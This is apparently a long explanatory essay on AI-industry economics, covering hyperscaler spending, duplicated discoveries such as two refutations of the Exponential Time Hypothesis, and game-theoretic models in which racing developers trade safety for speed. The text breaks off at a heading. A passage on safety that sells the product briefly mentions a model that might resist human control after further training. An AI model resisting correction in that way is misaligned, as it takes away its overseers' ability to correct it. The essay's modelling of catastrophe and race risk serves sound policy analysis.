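The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest data center companies rising from $154 billion in 2023 to $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect it to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and level off near that amount through 2030.

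Frontier developers rent much of this capacity, and Anthropic's computing bill has risen even faster than these companies' spending. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year.

Pay has risen too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million to some of his staff. Altman was describing a rival's offers, so the figure may be too high.

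New models also come out more often. In Epoch AI's list of release dates, which runs to December 2025, Anthropic released a new model, excluding its smallest ones, every 119 days on average between July 2023 and February 2025, and every 68 days from then until November 2025. Release frequency is weaker evidence of effort than the budgets, since a company can release more often by making each improvement smaller.

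### Rivals or customers?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came close to describing a rat race when he told Bloomberg in July 2024 that AI companies might well be building too much. He said each was still acting rationally, because a company that fell behind would be badly placed for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

Executives usually give reasons other than fear of competitors for their AI spending. In October 2025 Zuckerberg said that a much larger investment was "very likely to be profitable", according to TrendForce. In April 2026 Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, cited "unprecedented internal and external demand" for computing, according to Stocktwits' *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics*. Both were talking to investors, who would rather hear about customers than about fear of competitors. But the companies do have customers,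 and Alphabet and Microsoft reported strong cloud growth in October 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*).

Demand and rivalry are hard to separate because some customers are themselves racing. If Anthropic rents more chips to stay ahead of OpenAI, the cloud company that owns the chips records this as demand. Rivalry can also affect when a company spends to serve ordinary customers, since a company with no competitors could make them wait. Amazon's management told investors that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but "that's not the world that we live in".

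The rising spending plans in the table could reflect companies matching their rivals, but they could also reflect growing demand and higher prices for parts. In April, Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion in 2026 and attributed about $25 billion of that, or 13%, to higher component prices, which buy no extra computing.

Distinguishing spending that matches rivals from spending that meets demand would require companies whose own sales and whose rivals' budgets moved in different directions. Microsoft is a partial test because it plans to spend $50 billion less than Amazon in 2026, yet it forecast strong cloud growth and had healthier cash flow than expected, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026). The comparison isn't exact, because Amazon's total includes its retail business, but Microsoft has not obviously suffered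 from spending less. Meta better fits the idea that companies spend to match rivals. It is building capacity for its Muse agent, which it expects to become profitable only after running costs fall sharply and revenue rises.

Overall, rivalry seems to explain when companies spend, and why some of them spend ahead of revenue, better than it explains the total.

### What the money has bought

AI models have improved faster as spending has grown. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose almost twice as fast in 2024 and 2025 as in the two years before. Capital spending slightly more than doubled between the same periods, from $313 billion to $657 billion, according to Vanguard. So the improvement per dollar stayed roughly level, or fell a little.

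By itself, this comes close to involution. But points on the index aren't all worth the same. Ten points that turn a chatbot into a competent programmer could be worth far more than the previous ten. Much of the spending also goes to serving customers or to buildings that will open later. The acceleration coincided with a new method, training models to reason at length, which developers might have found on smaller budgets.

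Users have gained from lower prices and better models. More than a billion people now use AI, and many pay nothing, so their benefit does not appear in any company's revenue.

The effect on the wider economy is harder to judge. Building a data center raises GDP even if nobody uses it, so growth during a construction boom is a poor measure of what AI is worth.

Productivity is a better guide to what the extra spending yields. Large gains may be slow to appear, since businesses often take years to reorganize around a new technology. But the gains would not need to be huge to cover the cost. In an economy of about $30 trillion, a lasting 1% rise in output is worth $300 billion a year.

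### Dearer memory for everyone else

Data centers use the same kinds of memory chips as phones and laptops, so when memory is scarce, data center orders raise prices for other buyers too. Samsung expects the shortage of AI memory to get worse in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*.

Part of the higher price of memory is a transfer to chipmakers, and Samsung's profit margin has reached a record 72%. If phone and laptop makers produce less because memory is scarce, the devices they don't make are a real loss, although society gets data centers in exchange.

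A high bid for a scarce part normally indicates that the bidder has a valuable use for it, but it is a weaker sign when bidders are competing for rank. Suppose a memory chip would be worth $50 in a phone, and an AI developer bids $70 for it. If $30 of that bid reflects customers the developer hopes to take from a rival, the chip is worth only $40 to society in the data center, so society loses $10 when the developer gets it. Bids also depend on what people can afford, so Google can outbid a buyer who needs a $150 phone.

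### Two refutations of the same hypothesis

The scientific results of 2026 are the most impressive return on the spending. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, his field had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%.

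Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic released on the same day refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Because both developers made the same discovery, it is possible to ask what the second one added.

ETH concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Given *n* on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, you must find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each new switch doubles the work. Faster methods exist, but under ETH the work still had to grow at least as fast as 2 to the power *cn*, for some fixed *c* above zero. If *c* were 0.1, for example, the work would double with every ten switches. With the new algorithms, the work grows more slowly than 2 to the power *cn*, however small *c* is, once *n* is large enough.

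The second refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), Anthropic's, gave researchers independent confirmation and a slightly stronger computer check. Anthropic's machine-checked proof covers its main theorem, while OpenAI's covers a slower running time than its paper states, though still fast enough to refute ETH, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). But other confirmation came quickly. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs by October 28.

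The second refutation was also cheap. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that the company's model produced 14 million tokens of output to find the algorithm. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's earlier results, which took between 1 and 20 million tokens each, cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 apiece. Making the proofs readable probably cost more, since a team at OpenAI spent ten days rewriting its first version. Building two models capable of the discovery was the expensive duplication, but developers built those models for many other uses too.

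Work can be duplicated even without rival developers. In *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, Hall describes an MIT student and a pair of University of California cryptographers who both used the same OpenAI model to prove the same result in 2026.

Both models found their algorithms on October 16, so once the models existed, removing either company would not have delayed the discovery by even a day. Rivalry could still have brought the discovery forward by giving both companies such capable models sooner.

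The speedup in AI progress gives a rough idea of how much time the extra spending could have saved. Growth on Epoch AI's index sped up in April 2024. At the old rate, developers would have reached their December 2025 level in about June 2027, about a year and a half later. Not all of that time is due to rivalry, because new methods and growing demand would also have sped up a less competitive industry.

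A second developer is worth more when the outcome is uncertain, as with the two laboratories looking for the same drug. OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it tried for the October 6 release. Taking that rate as 10%, a second developer's model with the same rate would raise the total to 19% if its successes were independent of the first model's, but would add nothing if it solved exactly the same problems. The matching refutations suggest a lot of overlap, but one coincidence is weak evidence about thousands of other problems.

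Knowing the result sooner has had almost no practical value so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods people already use.

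Researchers gained more. By Anthropic's count, over 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger, about 30 a year since 1999. If researchers had continued at that rate for another year and a half, they would have written about 45 more. At an illustrative $100,000 of work per paper, the refutation redirected about $4.5 million of effort. This estimate may be too low, since the hypothesis had become more popular, or too high, since some of the work would have been useful anyway. Either way, the amount is far smaller than the cost of a frontier model.

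The ideas in the proof could eventually be worth much more. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the results of October 6 but expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its later manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". If proofs arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, producing the next hundred a few months sooner may bring little benefit. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that mathematicians worry about damage to peer review and the training of graduate students, which could leave fewer people able to use the results.

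### The value of going faster

AI's total benefit doesn't settle whether the race is wasteful, because the waste premise concerns the difference between outcomes with and without racing. In the ETH example, a slower race would probably still have produced the refutation, but later.

Suppose a new generation of models will be worth $600 billion a year to society, after subtracting the cost of running them. Racing would deliver the models sooner but cost an extra $200 billion, excluding transfers.

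| Racing brings the models forward by | Benefit of having them sooner | Net gain from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $100 billion | −$100 billion |
| 4 months | $200 billion | 0 |
| 12 months | $600 billion | +$400 billion |

The extra $200 billion is wasteful if it saves less than four months, even though the models are worth about $6 trillion over ten years in every row. This applies the b − h test from contest theory to time and leaves aside any added risk of serious harm.

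Being early is also expensive because the cost of training falls quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $550 million in four months. Two developers who both waited would save $900 million between them, so the extra spending is justified only if having the models four months sooner is worth at least that much.

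That is a low bar for models with hundreds of millions of users. If 300 million people each gained $10 a year from the better models, four months of use would be worth $1 billion. Some of the saving might also never appear, because frontier developers discover many of the methods that make training cheaper, and they might discover them more slowly if they all waited.

The argument that the extra spending is wasteful is stronger for the hundreds of billions of dollars going into capacity, if companies are building it before users need it. It depends little on a few large training runs.

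### Where waste is most likely

Servers used by paying customers look least wasteful, because their owners would have needed many of them in a slower race too. Research that others can copy also looks productive, in line with the large spillovers Bloom and colleagues found. Methods that make models cheaper to run are especially useful because they free up chips and electricity for other work.

Data center buildings are a safer investment than the machines inside them. Google puts about 35% of its technical infrastructure spending into data centers, which last between seven and 40 years, and 65% into servers and networking equipment, which last about six. An empty building may be used later, as the unused fiber from the telecom boom was. But leaving the servers and networking equipment idle for a year wastes about $11 billion of every $100 billion invested in these proportions. Companies that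 buy equipment before they need it during a memory shortage also push up prices for everyone else.

Secret experiments are a likely source of waste. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only a minority going to the final training of the models it released. Companies reveal some of their successes by releasing products, but they rarely publish their failures, so several developers may pay to test the same unsuccessful idea. Repeating an experiment is useful when the results are uncertain, but a developer that doesn't know what its rivals have tried cannot judge whether another attempt is worthwhile.

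Very high pay is mostly a transfer, so it is less wasteful than it looks. The loss comes from projects that stall when people leave, and from talented people who would have done more good in another field.

Measuring the marginal gain would require data that companies mostly keep private. The most useful data would show how much of their computing goes to serving customers, training and experiments, and how much sits idle. Developers could also publish the problems their models failed to solve, which would show how much a second model adds. To test for matched spending, economists could check whether a company raises its budget after a rival does, even when its own orders have not changed.

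The value of a few months of AI progress is easier to study. Researchers could ask users how much they would have to be paid to go back to a model from four months ago, then make some of them a real offer. They could also use delayed releases, for example by comparing the output of Anthropic's employees during their head start with Mythos Preview to that of similar programmers elsewhere. The difference would give an estimate of what early access was worth, at least for writing software.

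## Models of racing in which safety loses to speed

Even if earlier benefits justify extra spending on AI, that spending could still make the race more dangerous. A developer that tests a new model for three months may lose its lead to one that tests for three weeks, so rivals can compete by taking less care as well as by spending more. Several researchers have modelled this trade-off between speed and safety mathematically, and most conclude that competition raises the risk of disaster. That conclusion depends on what they assume about safety work, the prize and who suffers if something goes wrong.

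### Cutting safety to finish first

The best-known model appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

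A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If µ is 0.5, a team that gives up all safety will beat any team that is fully safe. If µ is 10, giving up all safety adds only 1 to a score that mostly depends on skill, so it seldom changes who wins.

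Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level slightly, by x, raises its chance of winning by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, because it makes a difference only if the AI works. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by x. The gain and the loss balance when

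safety level = µ/(e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, a µ of 2 and an e of 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity would cut it to 20%.

More teams and more information both tend to increase the danger. With the same µ and e, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
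|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information does harm because the leader learns how close the next team is. At e = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the second team would have reason to cut its own safety and overtake. The leading AI systems are often nearly level and their test scores are public, which is close to the most dangerous case in this model.

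Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks, much as the participants who fell behind did in the race experiment. Adding teams then makes it less likely that a weak team wins. If µ is 6 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

All these results depend on subtracting safety from capability, so that any extra care slows a team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar model and explicitly assumes that the technical standards needed for higher safety are costly and therefore slow a developer down. If the standards didn't slow developers down, every team could choose full safety and lose nothing.

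### How unsafe development spreads

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), 100 simulated developers race in pairs. They tend to copy whoever is doing better, as the players in the involution games do.

Safe developers pay a cost c in every round of work. Unsafe developers skip this cost and work s times as fast, but they may suffer a disaster and lose everything they have earned. The probability of disaster is p for a developer who is unsafe throughout. Each round brings in revenue, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Developers who finish together share the prize.

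In a short race for a huge prize, the revenue and the cost c hardly matter. Suppose the prize is worth 100, s is 1.5 and p is 60%. Han and colleagues average earnings over the length of the race, so winning in two-thirds of the time makes the prize count as 150. An unsafe developer has a 40% chance of keeping the prize. Each developer's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
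|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, unsafe development spreads until everyone gets 30 instead of 50.

More generally, all developers do better if everyone is safe when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. But unsafe development tends to spread until p reaches 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these limits the dilemma zone. In its upper part, from 67% to 78%, a developer facing a safe rival does best by being safe too. Unsafe development usually spreads even there, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing.

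The size of the speed advantage matters less than the rule that the faster developer takes the whole prize. If unsafe developers were only 1% faster, the dilemma zone would still run from 1% to 67%. Cutting corners for a small lead would be much less tempting where a close second earns nearly as much as the winner, as often happens when AI companies compete for customers. The dilemma zone grows when more developers join each race, because one unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

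When the chance of a disaster is below 33%, developers do better if they all act unsafely, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could then do harm. But they measure welfare by the developers' earnings. If a disaster also struck the public, the developers' finishing sooner would hardly justify a 30% chance of it.

Long races are different because developers depend mainly on their revenue, and a product earns nothing in a round if others discover that it is unsafe. Suppose each round is worth 4 to the two developers together, safety costs each of them 1, others discover unsafe work half the time, and p is 10%. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 1.35 each, yet safe development still spreads, so the developers are more careful than is good for their own profits.

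### Why a company might race at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the danger increases.

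When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (Dziuda, UChicago Harris, 2026).

In an invented example, five equal companies are racing to build AGI. Success is worth 100 to the winner, and there is a 60% chance of a disaster that costs every company 100. Each company expects to lose 52, because its one-in-five chance of winning if there is no disaster is worth 8 and the expected cost of the disaster is 60. A company that quits without changing the risk expects to lose 60, so it stays in, although it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if quitting lowered the risk to 50%, the company would expect to lose only 50, so it would quit.

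Limiting resources can increase the risk of doom in this model. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of companies. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because companies can do more safety work while also moving faster. A cap on computing power could then leave them with too little for safety. Above it, extra resources increase the risk, so a cap is more likely to help.

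Dziuda therefore favors policies that limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. Such policies could have drawbacks, since competition has given users lower prices and better models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances, as can a credible commitment by one company to go slower, to which rivals respond by slowing down too. The companies might also support regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that applied to all of them would ease the pressure on each to race.

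### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a starker conclusion with real-options theory, which economists use to value the ability to postpone an investment. Uncertainty usually makes waiting more valuable, because an investor can learn more before spending money it cannot recover. Tan argues that the value of waiting doesn't restrain a race when a disaster would hurt everyone.

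Two players can deploy AGI, and whoever does so first takes the whole prize, V. Deploying costs I. The AGI is safe with probability q, and otherwise each player suffers a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are

deploying first: qV − (1 − q)D − I

waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − q)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − q)D, is the same whether a player deploys first or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice. Deploying first is better than waiting whenever V is above I/q, but it brings an expected profit only when V is above (I + (1 − q)D)/q. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

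If q is 80%, I is 10 and D is 200, the suicide region runs from V = 12.5 to V = 62.5. When V is 50, a player expects to lose 10 by deploying first and 40 by waiting. If D doubles to 400, the lower limit stays at 12.5 but the upper limit rises to 112.5, so a worse disaster widens the range in which players deploy at a loss.

The disaster cancels out only if one player's decision to wait does nothing to reduce the risk. Suppose instead that the rival would respond by testing for longer, which would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. With a D of 200, the first player would expect to lose 10 whether it waited or deployed first. With a D of 400, it would expect to lose 20 by waiting and 50 by deploying first, so a worse disaster would be a reason to wait.

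Abraham and colleagues found that cooperation can be stable when the risk is large enough compared with the advantage of being first. Tan disagrees because the players in Tan's model assume that the rival is already rushing ahead, while those in the earlier model decide before a race begins.

A developer's wish to prevent a disaster can strengthen its incentive to race. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If D is 200, deploying first reduces its expected loss from a disaster by 20, which is more than the cost of 10, so it would deploy even if the AGI earned nothing. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. Each developer could believe that its own AGI is safer, although at most one of them would be right.

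Tan suggests penalizing whoever deploys an unsafe system, because a penalty that falls on only one player does not cancel out. In this example, a penalty of 200 would be enough to stop players from deploying at an expected loss, and 400 would make them wait until deployment was worthwhile for both together. Tan acknowledges that no company could pay twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller penalty would still narrow the suicide region. Players would also wait until deployment benefited both if the loser received about 44% of the prize.

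### The prize and the shared danger

A developer might race because it wants to win or because much of the danger falls on others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three developers go through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, puts 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers.

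Developers in this model cannot cut their safety budgets, but racing is still dangerous because capability grows before researchers have learned enough to control it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger similarly depends on how far capability is ahead of safety.

Two forces push the three developers to go faster than they would under a common rule, which sets a single research share for all of them at the level that maximizes their joint payoff. The first is the contest for a commercial prize, which a developer is more likely to win if it finishes early. A one-year lead makes it 2.5 times as likely to win as a given rival. The second is the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three, but a developer that speeds up counts only its own loss, a third of the total.

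Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole period. When it is low, it roughly equals the probability of a catastrophe. A developer accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the hazard by at least

N × r + k × (N − 1) × m

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, k is how strongly the prize depends on finishing early, and m is the prize's share of everything at stake for the developers. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, k = 0.075 and m = 0.5, this comes to 8.25%. Under a common rule it is only 0.25%, because nobody can gain on a rival and the developers count all the harm to one another.

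| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, it accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. But if the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39%.

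The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the harm in effect gives the prize three times as much weight. If it counted all the harm, the hazard reduction it requires before accepting a month's delay would fall from 8.25% to 2.75% for the same prize. Neither force alone would produce anything close to the racing pace, so no single percentage describes the contest's contribution. Gan also repeats the calculation with a lower level of danger.

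| Chance of catastrophe under racing | Gap explained by the contest if removed first | If removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

### How much the numbers depend on assumptions

Gan assumes the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and sets k at the value that makes this their best choice. No market data show that a one-year lead makes a developer 2.5 times as likely to win. If k were half as large, the takeoff would last about 29 months, with a 49% chance of catastrophe. If k were twice as large, it would last less than 15 months, with an 81% chance.

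The calibration fails if the chance of catastrophe under racing is below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality would then be enough to push developers past the assumed speed even without the contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's figure, but the main result depends on a much more pessimistic view of the danger than the surveys report.

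The 69 months may not be best for society either, because the common rule maximizes the developers' own expected value and leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and customers' gains from better models. The rule also nearly halts research. If it could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

Slowing down helps in this model because researchers learn about safety as time passes. Without this learning, a slower takeoff would be more dangerous because developers would spend more months running hazardous systems. Even a common rule would also not slow them down in that case. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at the same rate however capable AI systems are. If researchers learn much more from advanced systems, as supporters of racing often argue, early delay would be worth less.

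### What restraint and audits can do

If one of the three developers in Gan's model slows to the common-rule pace, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. If the other two did not slow at all, the chance would be about 61%. The rivals slow down rather than speeding up to exploit the cautious developer, but the risk stays high mainly because they are still going fast.

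The cautious developer would finish about four years after the others, which by Gan's formula would cut its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 1%. A voluntary promise to go slowly would be hard to keep, because each developer would gain by speeding up again.

Requiring more safety work helps, but developers respond by racing faster. When all three must put 25% of their computing power into safety instead of 5%, they raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls by 21 percentage points, to 54%, which would be a large gain in safety, but the same safety effort under a common rule brings it down to 4%. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but does not limit speed.

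The size of this response depends on the model's omission of customers. A developer that puts 25% of its computing power into safety and 75% into capability research has none left to serve them. Real developers need revenue, so they probably could not offset a safety requirement as much. The model also cannot show how often auditors would find a dangerous flaw and stop a release.

Complete openness would work much better in Gan's model. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, any research would advance everyone's systems together, so none could get ahead. Each developer would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. This is consistent with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information increases the danger, because their finding concerns knowing that a rival is close behind, rather than having all its discoveries. In practice, developers publish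 late and keep some work secret, and foreign competitors could also use the published findings.

### When safety helps to sell the product

Safety and speed are not always at odds. A coding assistant that follows instructions reliably is safer and more useful than one that sometimes deletes files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety spending is hard to separate from improvements in product quality and argues that fierce competition should encourage companies to prevent many kinds of accidents.

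Suppose the model by Armstrong and colleagues is changed so that a safer team attracts more customers, and their money lets it recover half the speed it loses to safety work. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, a µ of 2 and an e of 1, the safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If the team could recover 60% or more, every team would choose full safety. Safety work would still slow developers down slightly, but not enough to make cutting it worthwhile.

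This works only for dangers that customers notice and care about. A business can tell if a chatbot leaks its data, but it can't easily tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or resist human control after several more rounds of training. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that companies neglect research on such rare catastrophes.

Losing customers is also a weak deterrent if the final prize is large enough. In the short races that Han and colleagues study, the chance of being caught with an unsafe product makes almost no difference, because a developer that is caught loses only a little revenue on the way to a huge prize.

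## Evidence on whether competition weakens AI safety

Most mathematical models of AI races predict that developers will give up safety for speed, but these models usually include the assumption that safety work slows developers down. Developers' actual behavior is a better test, although it can be hard to interpret. A developer may weaken its safeguards for reasons unrelated to rivals. Its safety margin can also shrink even as it does more safety work, if the capability of its systems grows faster.

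### A race for a £2 prize

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Races lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

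Whoever had taken the most steps at the end won £2, and tied players got £1 each. Players also earned a few pence per round, and the unsafe choice always paid more. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

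Under these rules, a player's expected earnings from a nine-round race are as follows.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players are always safe | £1.18 | £1.18 | £1.18 |
| Both players are always unsafe | £1.22 | £0.54 | £0.14 |
| The player is unsafe once and the rival never is | £2.18 | £2.06 | £1.99 |

After the first round, participants made the unsafe choice 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general willingness to gamble would affect how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved.

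The bottom row of the table suggests one reason the higher risk made so little difference. A single unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who made none, and it added little risk even in the 90% group.

The other findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that the odds of a participant choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

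The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind was significantly linked to choosing unsafe development in only one of the four statistical models that included race position, and that link applied to rounds after both players had been safe. In one of the simpler models, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to be unsafe, though this could have been due to chance.

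The experiment also had no group without a rival. Since unsafe development paid more in every round, some participants might have chosen it even with nobody to race against. The results therefore cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

This game, played by ordinary people for a £2 prize, gives some support to the idea that corner-cutting spreads from one competitor to the next, but it can't show how often companies behave this way. Companies make such decisions over weeks or months, with advice from engineers and lawyers, and they have reputations to protect. Higher stakes could make them more careful than the participants, or more desperate to win. A setback in the game also hurt only the winner, whereas a dangerous AI system could hurt many other people.

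### Role-playing the race

Experts have played out the same conflict in a more elaborate game, Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. They choose policies and research projects, sometimes in secret, as they work toward AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll usually helps decide whether the finished system is safe.

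In the games, the companies almost always ended up racing when research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments that AI safety was important, but often neglected it in their own research until near the end of the game. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay, but no team delayed over imminent safety concerns. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because in at least 25 of the games most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

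Players were sometimes more cautious earlier. Games that included a pause in development before the most advanced stage often ended better. In almost every game, at least one team advocated for AI safety, though the facilitators suspected that some did so to gain influence.

The games are weak evidence about real companies. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had filled out record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted first. Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, when a team that waited had no later turn to benefit from. A real company that delays a model by three months can still sell it afterward.

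### Permission to be less careful

Companies' own safety policies are more direct evidence, because some state what the company may do if a rival is less careful. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. A version from October 2024 went further by allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small, and promised to be open about the danger and to press the US government for regulation.

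OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, which allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

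Competition is the reason for these clauses, since they apply only when a rival acts. But a clause like this doesn't make any model less safe until a company uses it, and a policy with an exception may be easier to keep than one without. The danger is that many companies could each justify relaxing their safeguards because each adds only a little risk. If one reckless developer creates a 5% chance of catastrophe, and ten others each add half a percentage point by relaxing their safeguards, the ten together roughly double the risk, to about 10%.

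### Anthropic's promise to pause

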